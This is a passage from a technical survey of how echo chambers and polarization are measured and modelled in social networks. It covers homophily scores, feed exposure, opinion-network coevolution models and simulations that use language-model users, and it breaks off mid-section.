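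*On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks* (Karimi and Oliveira, 2022) shows that the assortativity score depends on group size, even when people's preferences stay the same. Suppose that any two people are four times as likely to form a link if they agree. By the paper's formula, assortativity is 0.60 when the groups are equal in size, 0.44 when the minority is 20% of the population, and 0.16 when it is 5%.

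To correct for this, Karimi and Oliveira divide the share of links between each pair of groups by the product of the groups' sizes. They then rescale the shares to add up to one, which gives a score of 0.60 in all three cases. On the programming site GitHub, where women made up 6% of the network, the correction raised assortativity by gender from 0.04 to about 0.15. Among computer scientists who publish together, the corrected score stayed at around 0.15 between 1980 and 2010. The uncorrected score rose, which looks like growing homophily, but the share of women nearly doubled over the same period.

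Neither version shows whether the two groups behave differently. If a minority strongly prefers its own members and the majority prefers the minority just as strongly, both scores are zero. The auditor should therefore report each group's figures separately. For networks with more than two groups, *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures* (2024) proposes a score called "unbiased homophily" that doesn't favor any particular number of groups or balance of group sizes.

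### Modularity and other measures of division

Modularity measures how well a network divides into communities. It is the share of links that fall inside communities, minus the share expected if everyone kept the same number of links but had random partners. An algorithm usually finds the communities from the links alone, so the auditor doesn't need to know anyone's views. For the same reason, a high score doesn't prove that the network is an echo chamber. The two closed villages from earlier have a modularity of 0.5, the highest possible for two groups, even though each village has two supporters and two opponents of the road.

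If the auditor uses opinion groups instead of communities, modularity is just S − C, the top half of the assortativity formula.

A high score may not reflect a real division. *Separating Polarization from Noise* (Salloum, Chen and Kivelä, 2021) tested eight structural scores, including modularity and the E-I index, and found that random networks can score high on all of them. To score a network, an algorithm searches for the best way to split it in two. In a sparse network, it can usually find a split that crosses few links, even if the links are random. The problem shrinks as people have more links.

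One of the eight scores, random walk controversy, measures how often someone who follows links at random from one side ends up on the same side. A Twitter network about a British election debate scored 0.57. When Salloum and colleagues shuffled its links without changing how many each user had, the score still averaged 0.27. A Finnish network on a proposed transgender law scored 0.68, but its shuffled versions averaged 0.74. Users with very many links can keep the random walk on one side, even without a real division.

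The remedy is to shuffle the network many times, find the best division of each shuffled version, and subtract the average score of these versions from the real network's score. Salloum and colleagues tried this on 203 Twitter networks. They labeled 183 of them as polarized or not by reading samples of tweets, and took the labels for the other 20 from an earlier study. After the correction, all eight scores matched the labels better than any uncorrected score had. For a follow network, the shuffling should preserve how many leaders and followers each user has.

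### What people actually see

Links show whose news can reach a user, but the user's feed may be much more one-sided than their links. Suppose Ana supports the road and follows ten people, five who support it and five who oppose it. Her links are as evenly mixed as possible.

But leaders forward only what they like. The five supporters follow the road debate closely, and each forwards eight different articles in favor of the road. The five opponents became Ana's leaders because they share her interest in football and gardening. Road news bores them, so each forwards only one article against the road. Ana receives 45 articles about the road, and five of them, or 11%, oppose her view. If she reads only the 20 top-ranked articles and just one of those opposes her view, the figure drops to 5%.

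The survey by Wang and colleagues calls the share of opposing content the cross-cutting ratio, and one minus this share exposure bias. Both can mislead if the total includes posts that take no side. If Ana also receives 200 posts about football, her cross-cutting ratio falls from 11% to 2%, although she sees the same articles about the road. The ratio should also be compared with the level expected by chance. If only 11% of all articles about the road oppose it, her feed reflects what people publish.

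Users can also receive views they reject from people they agree with. In the model by Zhao and colleagues, people repost anything close enough to their own opinion. Suppose people accept opinions within 0.45 of their own, and Ana is at 0, Ben at 0.4 and Carl at 0.8. Ana follows Ben and accepts his opinion, and Ben accepts Carl's. If Ben reposts Carl, Ana sees an opinion 0.8 away from her own, which she rejects.

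An audit can show where a user's political exposure narrows by measuring it at several stages. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2025) used automated accounts to compare the politics of the accounts they followed with what Twitter showed them in its chronological and algorithmic feeds. A gap between the follow list and the chronological feed comes from how much each followed account posts, and a gap between the two feeds comes from the algorithm. The test accounts never liked or posted anything, so this design can't detect a feed that narrows in response to a user's reactions. *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* includes reactions, comparing the political news that 208 million users could have seen, what they saw and what they engaged with. It finds that segregation increases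 from each stage to the next.

Outside researchers often have data only on engagement. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) uses retweets to measure how much the audiences of Italian politicians and news outlets overlap. Someone who reads both sides but retweets only one will look segregated by this measure. The paper's model therefore estimates what users saw separately from how they reacted, but it has to infer what they saw from the same retweets.

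The average opinion in a feed doesn't show how varied the opinions are. If a moderate sees only extreme posts, half from each side, the feed's average matches their own opinion. Wang and colleagues' "isolation index" therefore adds the variety of opinions in the feed to the distance between the feed's average and the user's opinion, so a lower score means more isolation. Variety of topics is a separate matter, because a feed can cover many subjects but present only one side of each.

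### The spread of opinions

Polarization concerns the whole population, so a simple measure is the standard deviation of everyone's opinions. It shows how far apart people are but can't distinguish two camps from an even spread. The bimodality coefficient, another measure in the survey, is designed to detect two peaks in the distribution of opinions. Values above about 0.55 suggest two peaks, but strongly lopsided opinions can also produce such values.

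The coefficient also doesn't measure how far apart people's opinions are. In a large population, it has its maximum value of 1 whether half the people are at +0.1 and half at +0.3, or half are at −1 and half at +1. The standard deviation is 0.1 in the first case and 1 in the second, so an auditor needs both measures.

Another formula in the survey by Wang and colleagues adds up the differences in opinion between linked users and divides by the square of the number of users. This score can fall when people stop hearing from the other side. For example, suppose eight people, four at −1 and four at +1, each follow two people on their own side and two on the other. There are 16 links between opponents, each with a difference of 2, so the score is 32/64, or 0.5. If everyone then unfollows their opponents, the score falls to zero, although nobody has changed their mind. To measure polarization,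 the auditor should compare the opinions of all pairs of people, linked or not.

### One network, conflicting verdicts

Veider and colleagues define an echo chamber as a group of at least two people who all hold the same opinion and have no links to anyone outside the group. This suits a simulation in which networks break apart, but a single link to an outsider disqualifies a group. The definition in *Coherent belief and opinion propagation produces more echo chambers* allows up to half of a group's links to lead outside, but everyone in the group must be able to reach everyone else by following links in the direction they point. The members' opinions must also be practically identical and must not have moved apart since the group formed.

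The table applies both definitions to networks of 100 people who each follow four others. In the first three networks, two camps of 50 hold fixed, opposite opinions, and everyone in a camp can reach everyone else in it.

| Network | Same-view links | Assortativity | Echo chambers (Veider and colleagues) | Echo chambers (*Coherent belief*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No links between the camps | 100% | 1.00 | 2 | 2 |
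| One person follows someone in the other camp | 99.75% | 0.995 | 0 | 2 |
| One such link in each direction | 99.5% | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Camps of 80 and 20, random links | about 68% | about 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three networks are almost identical for their users, but the number of echo chambers drops from two to zero. A large platform will nearly always have a few links between camps, so a count of zero doesn't show that its debate is healthy.

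Veider and colleagues also define a network as polarized if both opinions survive and people agree with more than half of their contacts on average. All four networks meet this definition, including the one with random links, because chance alone gives 68% agreement when 80% of people hold one opinion and 20% hold the other. Veider and colleagues' simulations start with equal groups, where chance gives 50% agreement, but the balance can shift during a run.

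Zhao and colleagues use three indices. The first measures homophily, the share of links between people whose opinions are close, adjusted for chance. The second measures how uniform people's surroundings are, using the differences in opinion between users and their leaders. The third measures polarization, using the differences in opinion between all pairs of users. Zhao and colleagues stress that the three aren't equivalent. If everyone comes to agree, for example, the homophily index is at its maximum of 1, but the population isn't polarized at all.

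The homophily index is high in that case because its chance level is based on opinions at the start of the simulation, which are spread evenly from −1 to +1, and is never updated. With a tolerance of 0.45, about 40% of random pairs initially agree. (The paper's formula gives 42% because it subtracts an eighth of the squared tolerance instead of a quarter.) Once everyone agrees, random links would also score 1. To find out whether people are choosing like-minded leaders, an auditor should recalculate the chance level from current opinions.

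The second index comes closest to what people usually mean by an echo chamber, but it covers only follow links, not recommended posts. In the simulations, users follow 15 people on average and receive up to ten recommended posts at each step. The third index becomes less informative when there are more than two camps.

Complicated definitions are also easier to get wrong. *Coherent belief* is a corrected version of an earlier paper. A coding error in the test for whether opinions had moved apart made all the echo chamber counts in the earlier paper wrong. Five of the six hypotheses still held after the correction.

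### What a report on echo chambers should state

- The definition of an echo chamber, including any cutoffs, and whether a few outside links would change the result.
- Whether the report measures tastes or opinions, on which issue, and how the auditor found out people's views without relying on the links under study.
- The size of each group and its share of same-view links, next to the share that chance would give.
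- For modularity and similar scores, the average score of shuffled networks with the same numbers of links per user.
- The share of opposing content among posts that take a side, separately for what leaders forwarded, what the feed showed and what users engaged with, and the share among all such posts published.
- The spread of opinions across all users, linked or not, and whether they form separate camps.
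- The same figures from an earlier date, and from a comparison group without the algorithm if the report blames the algorithm.

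## Models in which opinions change along with links

In the rewiring simulations of Cimini and colleagues, following Ben changes what Ana reads but not her tastes. If Ben's posts also influence her tastes, she grows more like him, his similarity score rises, and the system becomes less likely to replace him.

Influence can also remove the reason for unfollowing someone. If Ana and Ben disagree about a new road, their disagreement stops mattering to the network once one of them changes their mind or cuts the link. A population tends toward agreement when opinions change faster than links, but when links change faster, people separate before they can persuade each other.

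### Copying a contact or moving a link

Holme and Newman (2006), in *Nonequilibrium phase transition in the coevolution of networks and opinions*, reduced this race to a single number, φ. Links in their model run both ways, and each person holds one of many possible opinions, such as a religion. Each step works like this:

1. The simulation picks a person at random.
2. With probability φ, that person moves one of their links, picked at random, to a random person who shares their opinion.
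3. Otherwise, the person copies the opinion of a random contact.

In an adaptive voter model, the simulation repeatedly picks a person and one of their contacts at random. With probability φ, the person moves that link to someone else. Otherwise, they adopt the contact's opinion. Suppose Ana has four contacts, only Ben disagrees with her, and φ is 0.4. When the simulation picks Ana, there is a 10% chance that she drops Ben and a 15% chance that she adopts his opinion. The other 75% of the time, it picks a contact who agrees with her, so she either moves that link or copies an opinion she already holds.

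The process stops only when no link joins two people who disagree. All of a person's contacts then share their opinion, whatever φ was, so a homophily score would be the same for every outcome, but the sizes of the groups differ.

Holme and Newman ran the model with 3,200 people, four contacts each on average, and about ten people per opinion at the start. If φ is 1, people never change their minds, and they sort themselves into groups of about ten. If φ is 0, links never move, and one opinion spreads through the largest connected part of the network, which includes about 98% of people in a random network this dense. The change from many small groups to one very large one happens around φ = 0.458. Near that point, a small change in how readily people move their links can determine whether most of the population ends up agreeing.

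The two extremes also differ in speed. The number of updates needed per person grows with the logarithm of the population when only links change, but in proportion to the population when only opinions change. In a very large network, sorting people by opinion is therefore much quicker than bringing everyone to the same opinion.

Later versions include features that make the network harder to split. *Localized active phase in the coevolving voter model with fixed links* (2026) makes some links permanent, as links to relatives or colleagues might be. The more links are permanent, the more often people have to rewire the others before the network splits. *Opinion dynamics* describes a family of models by Herrera and colleagues in which the network splits only if new links join similar people, and does so under a narrower range of conditions when people have more contacts.

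### Moving toward views close to one's own

Most opinions come in degrees, and people rarely adopt someone else's view completely. Bounded-confidence models represent an opinion as a number and let people influence each other only if their opinions are already close. *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization* (Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2019) describes the original version, in which two people meet at random and their opinions move closer together if they differ by less than a fixed tolerance.

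Sasahara, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence and Unfollowing Accelerate the Emergence of Echo Chambers*, added a feed and the option of unfollowing people. Opinions run from −1 to +1, and each user sees the ten latest posts from their leaders. At each step, one user goes through these stages:

1. The user moves part of the way toward the average of the posts within their tolerance and ignores the rest.
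2. The user reposts one of the agreeable posts or writes a new one.
3. With some probability, the user picks a post outside their tolerance, unfollows the leader who shared it and follows someone else.

Say Ana's opinion is at 0, with a tolerance of 0.4, and she sees posts at +0.1, +0.3 and +0.8. The first two are within her tolerance, and their average is +0.2. If people move halfway to the average, she moves to +0.1. The post at +0.8 doesn't change her opinion, but she may unfollow the leader who shared it.

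With 100 users and a tolerance of 0.4, users usually split into two groups with different opinions and no links between them. A larger tolerance could bring everyone together. Influence without unfollowing sometimes divided opinions after a long time but left the links unchanged. Unfollowing without influence separated the network, also very slowly. When influence and unfollowing were both fairly strong, separate like-minded groups formed about ten times faster than when either was weak.

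Sasahara and colleagues call this outcome polarization, but it isn't always a move toward extremes. Users only move toward posts they see, so nobody can go beyond the range of opinions already in circulation. Opinions start out evenly spread, with a standard deviation of 0.58. If they end in two equal camps at −0.5 and +0.5, the standard deviation falls to 0.5, which means opinions are slightly less spread out than at the start.

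Sasahara and colleagues also varied how users replaced someone they had unfollowed. Users could follow a random user, the original poster of a reposted message, or someone who had recently posted an agreeable message. The number and variety of opinion groups at the end were similar in all three cases. But the network reached that state more than twice as fast when users were recommended people with agreeable posts, and following the original posters of reposted messages doubled the number of closed triangles, in which a user follows two people and one of those follows the other. The user who follows both can receive the same message twice, once from its author and once from the person who reposted it.

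Sasahara and colleagues compared the model with 18,470 Twitter users who had retweeted political messages before the 2010 US midterm elections. The simulated retweet network had about the same share of closed triangles as the real one. But the model always runs until no links remain between the camps, whereas the real network still had some. The researchers therefore stopped the simulation when its segregation matched Twitter's, so the match in segregation is built in, and the comparison can't show whether Twitter was heading toward complete separation.

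### Meeting people through shared contacts

Many platforms suggest people who share contacts with a user. In *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021) simulated this kind of rewiring, which ignores opinions, and found that the population could still polarize. In a summary for the University of Amsterdam, they explain that links between people with many mutual friends produce tight-knit communities, where diverging opinions can survive because members see fewer outside views. They call these communities "inadvertent echo chambers," since they can form without anyone avoiding disagreement.

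A news system could therefore help divide readers' opinions even if it uses no information about those opinions. If it links readers of the same football and gardening stories into tight groups, and the members of each group influence one another, the groups may drift toward different views about the road.

Veider and colleagues used an adaptive voter model to compare linking people to anyone like-minded in the network (global rewiring) with linking them to a like-minded contact of a contact (local rewiring). The model has 100 people, split equally between two opinions, and in the main results each person has four contacts on average. They ran each setting 500 times.

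When people moved their links often, global rewiring tended to produce two blocks of nearly equal size, one for each opinion. Local rewiring broke the network into many smaller groups and left far more people with no contacts. The most common group sizes under local rewiring were about 18 and 37 people in the two less clustered types of starting network, and about eight in the most clustered type. Simulations with 200 and 400 people gave similar results.

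Local rewiring also kept the two opinions more evenly balanced, which Veider and colleagues count as greater polarization. Their conclusion describes the opposite effect on this balance, but their results section is clear. The small groups probably preserve both opinions because no one can persuade a group's members to switch once the group has cut its outside links.

In the model, local rewiring isolates people because they can find new contacts only among their contacts' contacts. When Ana moves a link from Ben to Carl, Ben loses a contact. If Ben loses all his contacts, he can't find new ones, and nobody searching locally can find him. Under global rewiring, anyone who shares his opinion might still pick him.

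People in the news network can't become completely isolated, because they keep their leaders even after losing every follower. Veider and colleagues' finding that many people become completely isolated therefore doesn't apply to a system with one-way links and a fixed number of leaders.

Modelers also have to decide what happens when a search finds nobody suitable. Veider and colleagues leave the old link in place. In *Opinion Formation in a Spatially Constrained Coevolving Nonlinear Voter Model* (2026), people can link only to those within a certain distance, and they lose the old link if the search fails. The number of isolated people grows with the number of searches that fail before the population settles, so it isn't highest when people try to move links most often. Cimini and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing a leader only when a better one is found.

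### Whether links or opinions separate first

Zhao and colleagues asked whether the network separates before or after opinions divide. They simulated 500 users under rules that resemble those of Sasahara and colleagues, except that a user's new leader is always someone who wrote a recommended post the user agrees with. They ran each of 1,024 combinations of settings 36 times.

Whether opinions or the network split first depended mainly on the strength of influence relative to rewiring. In two runs with randomly recommended posts, users had the same 2.5% chance per step of replacing a leader they disagreed with. Opinions split first when users moved 5% of the way toward the views they accepted. At 0.5%, the network split first because users had time to change leaders before their opinions moved far.

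To classify runs, Zhao and colleagues plotted their homophily index, I_h, against their polarization index, I_p, and measured the area under the path:

I_w = ∫ I_h dI_p

For a run that ends with two separate camps, the area under the curve of homophily against polarization is 1 if links sort completely before opinions divide, because homophily is already 1 while polarization rises from 0 to 1. The area is 0 if opinions divide completely while links are still random. Actual runs fall between these extremes, and Zhao and colleagues used 0.6 as the cutoff between the two patterns.

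The type of recommendation mattered most when influence and rewiring were about equally strong. In that case, recommending posts with opinions close to the reader's tended to separate the network before opinions divided. Recommending posts by people who shared many contacts with the reader more often made opinions divide before the network separated. In some cases where influence was much stronger than rewiring, however, recommending by opinion also made opinions divide first.

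The formula for changing opinions may explain why recommending posts that match a user's opinion delays the division of opinions. Suppose six of Ana's 15 leaders post views within her tolerance, on average 0.2 above her own. Without recommendations, she moves toward a point 0.2 away. If she also sees ten recommended posts that match her opinion exactly, the average of all 16 is 0.075 away, so she moves less than half as far. The recommendations therefore slow the change in her opinion without affecting how likely she is to unfollow a leader and replace them.

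Network separation didn't always lead to divided opinions. Without reposting, nearly all the runs that Zhao and colleagues classified as separating first ended in general agreement. Some of this separation may not be sorting, since their homophily index also rises when everyone comes to agree. In runs that ended in agreement, recommending by opinion tended to avoid a temporary period of high polarization.

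When users could repost, however, opinions ended up divided in a substantial share of the runs in which the network separated first. These runs also had 34% more unfollowing than similar runs without reposting. Reposts carry views further, but users may unfollow a like-minded leader who reposts a view they reject.

How posts were chosen also affected the shape of the network. In runs where the network separated first, recommending by opinion produced 7% more closed triangles than recommending by shared contacts. The difference is small but surprising, because only the shared-contacts method uses links to choose posts. People with nearly the same opinion end up following one another anyway, so matching them by opinion also creates shared contacts.

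An automatic rewiring system would probably be at the end of the scale where links change fastest. If opinions change much more slowly than the system replaces leaders, as Cimini and colleagues assumed of tastes, then judging by the model, the network would separate before opinion surveys showed a change. An operator would therefore need to check the links before opinions divide.

### Opinion similarity and shared contacts compared

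*Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues, 2026) compares recommendations based on opinions with those based on shared contacts in one model. At every step, each person accepts one recommended contact and drops one existing contact at random. An algorithm draws the new contact from everyone the person isn't yet linked to, and some people are more likely to be drawn than others.

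Apart from a small amount of random noise, a candidate's chance of becoming a user's new contact depends on opinion similarity or shared contacts. With opinion similarity, the chance is proportional to 1 divided by the distance between the two opinions, raised to a power β. With shared contacts, it is proportional to the number of contacts in common, raised to a power η. Higher powers make the algorithm more selective. If Carl's opinion is 0.5 from Ana's and Dora's is 2 away, Carl is four times as likely as Dora to be Ana's new contact when β is 1 and 64 times as likely when β is 3. The ratios are the same for η values of 1 and 3 if Carl shares eight contacts with Ana and Dora shares two.

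After everyone has changed a link, they all update their opinions:

new opinion = 0.99 × old opinion + 0.1 × average of tanh(0.3 × contact's opinion)

The first term makes people's opinions drift slowly back toward zero as they lose interest in the topic. The second pulls them toward their contacts' side, and the function tanh limits how much any single contact can contribute, however extreme. If Ana and all her contacts are at +2, her next opinion is 2.03, so she becomes more extreme even though they already agree with her. If half of her contacts are at +2 and half are at −2, their influences cancel and she moves to 1.98. A group whose members interact only with each other ends up just below +10 or just above −10.

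In 50 simulations per setting, Dantas Franco and colleagues found that everybody eventually agreed on a strong opinion when selectivity was weak. When selectivity was strong, the population divided whether the algorithm made recommendations by opinion or by shared contacts. Recommending by opinion divided it at a lower power, around 1, and usually split the network into two groups of similar size. Recommending by shared contacts required a power above 1 and produced one tightly connected majority and many small groups that disagreed with it.

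They conclude that a network withstands fragmentation better when recommendations rely more on shared contacts. This is true at equal powers, but equal powers don't make opinion distance and the number of shared contacts equally selective. As a group comes to agree, the distances between its members' opinions shrink toward zero, and the weights based on them can become very large, up to a limit set by the noise. The number of contacts two people share can't grow this way, because it can't exceed the number either person has. An operator therefore can't use the thresholds to predict which of two real algorithms will fragment a network first.

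The lower polarization with shared contacts also doesn't necessarily mean that opinions are more moderate, because Dantas Franco and colleagues measured polarization by the standard deviation of opinions. If two camps are at −10 and +10, the standard deviation is 10 when they are equal in size but only 6 when one has 90% of the people. In the simulations, though, adding a weak preference for shared contacts to strong opinion matching could keep the network connected and make opinions less extreme.

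### Why the results seem to conflict

Veider and colleagues found that searching for new contacts among contacts' contacts fragments a network more than searching the whole network. Dantas Franco and colleagues found that choosing new contacts by shared contacts fragments it less easily than choosing them by opinion. Sasahara and colleagues found that the method of choosing new contacts makes little difference to the final opinion groups. The table shows how the models differ.

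| Model | Link the person drops | New contact | How opinions change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holme and Newman | Any | Anyone with the same opinion | Copying a contact |
| Veider and colleagues | Any | A like-minded person, anywhere or among contacts' contacts | Copying a contact |
| Sasahara and colleagues | One that carried a disagreeable post | A random user, the author of a repost, or the author of an agreeable post | Moving toward nearby views |
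| Zhao and colleagues | One that carried a disagreeable post | The author of an agreeable recommended post | Moving toward nearby views |
| Dantas Franco and colleagues | Any | Someone with a similar opinion, or with many shared contacts | Becoming more extreme among like-minded contacts |

Veider and colleagues always require the new contact to share the person's opinion, and vary only whether the search is global or local. Dantas Franco and colleagues let the search extend to everyone and vary whether opinion counts. Their opinion-based version is therefore close to Veider and colleagues' global rewiring, and both produce two blocks of similar size. In both papers, favoring people nearby in the network creates many small groups.

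The two papers differ only on how easily this happens, and their results don't contradict each other because they vary different settings. Veider and colleagues vary how often people move a link rather than copy an opinion. With local rewiring, small groups and isolated people appear even when people rarely move links. In the model by Dantas Franco and colleagues, everyone moves a link at every step, and only the selectivity of each move varies.

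In the model by Sasahara and colleagues, all three methods of finding new leaders produce similar end states because users drop only leaders who bring them posts they disagree with. If a randomly chosen replacement also brings such posts, the user can drop that person later, and enough repetitions remove every link between the camps. When people drop links at random, as in the model by Dantas Franco and colleagues, they also lose contacts they agree with, so the composition of the network depends much more on who replaces them. The news system resembles the model by Sasahara and colleagues because it always replaces the least similar leader.

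The number of groups also depends on how many opinions the model allows, so like-minded rewiring does not always produce two camps. Global rewiring leads to two blocks in Veider and colleagues' simulations partly because there are only two opinions. Holme and Newman started with hundreds of opinions, and frequent rewiring produced hundreds of small groups.

The models differ most in what happens to people who already agree. Copying leaves their opinions unchanged, as does a bounded-confidence model if their opinions are identical. In the model by Dantas Franco and colleagues, people who agree push one another toward an extreme. That model can't show whether like-minded groups become more extreme, because its update rule assumes that they do. *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions* cites a similar finding by Mäs and Bischofberger, that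 whether personalization is expected to increase polarization depends largely on the opinion model. Choosing between these rules requires evidence about how real people respond to agreement.

### Why local search looks good for taste and bad for opinion

In Cimini and colleagues' comparison, the best local search matched people's tastes almost as well as a search of the whole network. Local rewiring looks much worse in Veider and colleagues' results, partly because the two teams judge it by different standards. Cimini and colleagues count a link between similar people as a success and don't penalize the loss of links to others, while Veider and colleagues count the groups that form when those other links are gone. If Veider and colleagues had scored their networks by how well contacts matched, both kinds of rewiring would have done almost perfectly.

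A more important difference is how tastes and opinions are arranged. In the standard taste simulation, chains of taste-mates link users who have no topics in common, so the network can stay connected even if everyone follows only taste-mates.

Two opposing opinions have no such overlap. Half the population agrees with Ana completely and the other half not at all. If everybody links only to people who agree with them, the network must split into at least two parts. A perfectly matched network can therefore stay connected if people are matched by taste, but not if they are matched by a yes-or-no opinion, whichever search the system uses.

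As a rough rule, the taste simulation is the better guide to the risk in a real system when readers' approvals reflect many partly independent interests. The opinion models become more relevant when approvals mostly reflect which side people take on one dominant issue, because the taste vectors then effectively shrink to a single entry. This shift can happen gradually, for example during an election campaign, without any change to the algorithm.

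Fixed tastes also limit how similar people can become, but that limit disappears when people influence each other's tastes. Each new link between similar people can make them more similar, which makes people outside the group look like worse candidates for future links. A system that always ranks the more similar of two users higher has no built-in point at which this process stops.

Some of the harm, however, comes from the local search that Veider and colleagues simulate. With four contacts, Ana has about a dozen people two steps away, and at the start about half of them disagree with her, so she chooses from about six. In the taste simulation, she can choose from roughly 70 leaders' leaders as well as her followers. Veider and colleagues found fewer separate groups when people had more contacts, which suggests that a larger pool helps.

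Their local search is also limited to the neighborhood. Random draws, as in the hybrid of Cimini and colleagues, can reconnect groups that local search has cut off, but only when the candidate drawn is more similar to the user than the leader it would replace. If similarity is based on opinion, random draws would mostly reconnect groups that agree. They could merge many small like-minded groups into a few large ones, as global rewiring does, without restoring links between people who disagree.

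### When to switch recommendations on

If links and opinions affect each other, when recommendations begin could matter as much as how they are designed. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* tests this with 100 simulated users over 50 time steps. The users have fixed interests in 30 topics, so the results concern links and the variety of content, not opinions. Users can follow anyone whose posts they come across. A neural network recommends posts and is retrained every five steps on what users have done.

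Starting recommendations at step 40 instead of step 10 reduced transitivity, a measure of clustering, from 0.27 to 0.24 and increased the variety of content by 9%. (The abstract and the list of key findings state the comparison in reverse, but the explanation in the body supports this reading.) With the later start, posts spread about 13% less widely, while engagement differed by under 8%. A simple algorithm that matched posts to interests had nearly the same effect on transitivity as the neural network, so timing mattered more than the choice between these two algorithms.

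The proposed explanation is that people who meet without recommendations form some links between different groups, and these links survive after recommendations begin. By the framework's own estimate, this accounts for 58% of the effect. Another 15% arises because users who start late receive fewer recommendations. In a 50-step run, they receive them for ten steps, compared with 40 for users who start early.

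The short runs also make it hard to know whether the difference lasts. In longer simulations, the network's main measures settled only after about 80 steps, so the late version had little time to catch up. The effect on transitivity shrank in larger networks, from about 10% with 100 users to 6% with 5,000.

A delay might help even less if the system replaces leaders automatically. The early links between groups are useful only if they survive, and a rule that keeps removing each user's least similar leader would remove those links first. Users would have more time with a varied set of leaders before the system started, but it could then undo most of the benefit within a few dozen rounds.

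## Simulations with language-model users

In formula-driven models, the modeler decides in advance how people react to one another's opinions. Some researchers now use a language model to generate those reactions instead. They prompt it with a description of a person and a few posts, and treat its output as that person's reaction.

### How a simulated user reads, posts and follows

In these simulations, a language model generates each user's actions from a text prompt. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) simulate 100 people discussing whether governments should regulate advanced AI. When a user becomes active, the prompt gives a short biography, the user's stance on a five-point scale, and up to five recent posts by the user's contacts. The model selects whether to post, repost, reply or stay silent, and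 writes a message if the action needs one. That message may then appear in other users' prompts.

The language model updates a user's opinion in response to another prompt. In the simulation by Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues, the model reads one post along with a description of the user's current view and stubbornness. It picks one of eleven views, from extreme opposition to extreme support, and the simulation converts the choice to a number between −1 and +1. *Agent-based Modeling* (Jiang, Teng and colleagues, 2026) has the model write its reasoning, an opinion and a memory for the next round. A separate program, trained on rated arguments, converts the written opinion to a number.

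The language model often has no part in choosing the links. Ye and colleagues keep the links fixed, Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues add every recommended link, and Jiang and colleagues pick contacts with a formula. In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), however, the model also decides whom each user follows.

### What language adds

Suppose Ben's opinion of remote work is +0.6 and Ana's is −0.4. In most formula models, a post from Ben at +0.6 affects Ana the same way however he words it. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues tested two versions of such a post, one of which added that anyone who disagrees isn't paying attention. Simulated opponents moved an average of 0.23 toward the author after the neutral version, but only 0.06 after the dismissive one. A formula could include a number for rudeness, but the modeler would have to choose how much rudeness changes opinions.

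The language-model users also behaved somewhat like the users in bounded-confidence models. They were most likely to change their view when a post was 0.4 to 0.6 away from it, and much less likely when the post came from the opposite extreme. After a post from the other side, they moved further toward their own side in 27% to 40% of cases, depending on the language model.

That last result is weak evidence about people, because the prompt mentions that an agreeing post can strengthen a view and that a strongly opposing one can provoke resistance. The prompt doesn't require either reaction, but the modeler's assumption is still built in, through instructions instead of a formula.

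### Echo chambers without personalized ranking

Larooij and Törnberg built a minimal platform whose users could post, repost and follow one another. No algorithm matched posts to a reader's views, but users still ended up mostly following others from their own political side. A few accounts attracted most of the attention, and more partisan users had somewhat more influence.

They attribute this to a loop between reactions and links. Users repost what they react to, which makes some accounts more visible. Those accounts gain followers, whose reactions shape the next round. The taste-based rewiring system has a similar loop, but with an algorithm in place of the leaders.

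Larooij and Törnberg tried six interventions, which brought modest improvements at best and made some outcomes worse. Showing posts in chronological order spread attention more evenly but amplified extreme content. A "bridging" algorithm, which favors posts likely to build understanding between opposing groups, weakened the connection between partisanship and engagement and slightly increased contact across party lines. But it also concentrated attention on fewer accounts. Showing users more posts from the other side had no significant effect.

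These results show that echo chambers can form in such a system without personalized ranking, but they don't measure how often real people would form them. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about partisans and may simulate them as more partisan than they are.

### Recommending posts or recommending contacts

Changing what users see and changing whom they connect with could have different effects even if the algorithm picks the same people. In October 2026, Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues compared the two in a simulated network of 100 users with about five contacts each. At each of 200 steps, one user posted about remote work and the recipients updated their opinions.

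One method chose people by the share of contacts that two users had in common. The other followed links at random from a user, favoring links between people with similar opinions, and chose the users it reached most easily. The researchers used each method either to add 200 links before the simulation started or to show every post to four extra users. Because each link connects two users, the 200 links also give the average user four more contacts, so a post reaches about nine people either way.

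Without recommendations, the variance of opinions ended at 0.64, where 1 would mean two equal camps at opposite extremes. Recommendations raised it by 0.05 (for links based on shared contacts) to 0.12 (for exposure based on links and opinions), and all four increases were statistically significant.

Part of the increase came from users reading more posts. The table shows each version's results after the same number of exposures, which the versions with recommendations reach after about 113 steps. A reinforcing exposure is one where the author and reader are on the same side and the reader becomes more extreme.

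| Recommendation | Variance of opinions | Average distance from neutral | Reinforcing exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.80 | 89 |
| Links, by shared contacts | 0.68 | 0.85 | 116 |
| Links, by network and opinion | 0.69 | 0.86 | 128 |
| Exposure, by shared contacts | 0.68 | 0.85 | 97 |
| Exposure, by network and opinion | 0.72 | 0.87 | 105 |

The remaining differences in variance are 0.04 to 0.08, and Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues report no significance test for them. Recommending links and recommending posts had similar effects on polarization. More recommendations generally made opinions spread apart faster, but very large numbers sometimes led to less polarization than moderate numbers, perhaps because they brought in more posts from the other side.

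Most of the polarization seems to have come from ordinary posts between existing contacts. Judging by how the simulation draws its starting opinions, their variance begins between 0.1 and 0.2. Ordinary posts then raise it to 0.64, and recommendations add at most 0.12.

The comparison also doesn't test rewiring. New links were added without removing old ones, so no user lost a contact who disagreed with them. A system that replaces each user's least similar leader could have a larger effect.

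### Mixing language-model and formula-driven users

In September 2026, Jiang and colleagues put both kinds of user into one network that did rewire. Each of its 50 users has an original stance that never changes, taken from a real Reddit comment on gun control or abortion, and an expressed opinion that can move. Formula-driven users update theirs as follows:

new opinion = (average of contacts' opinions + ρ × original stance) / (1 + ρ)

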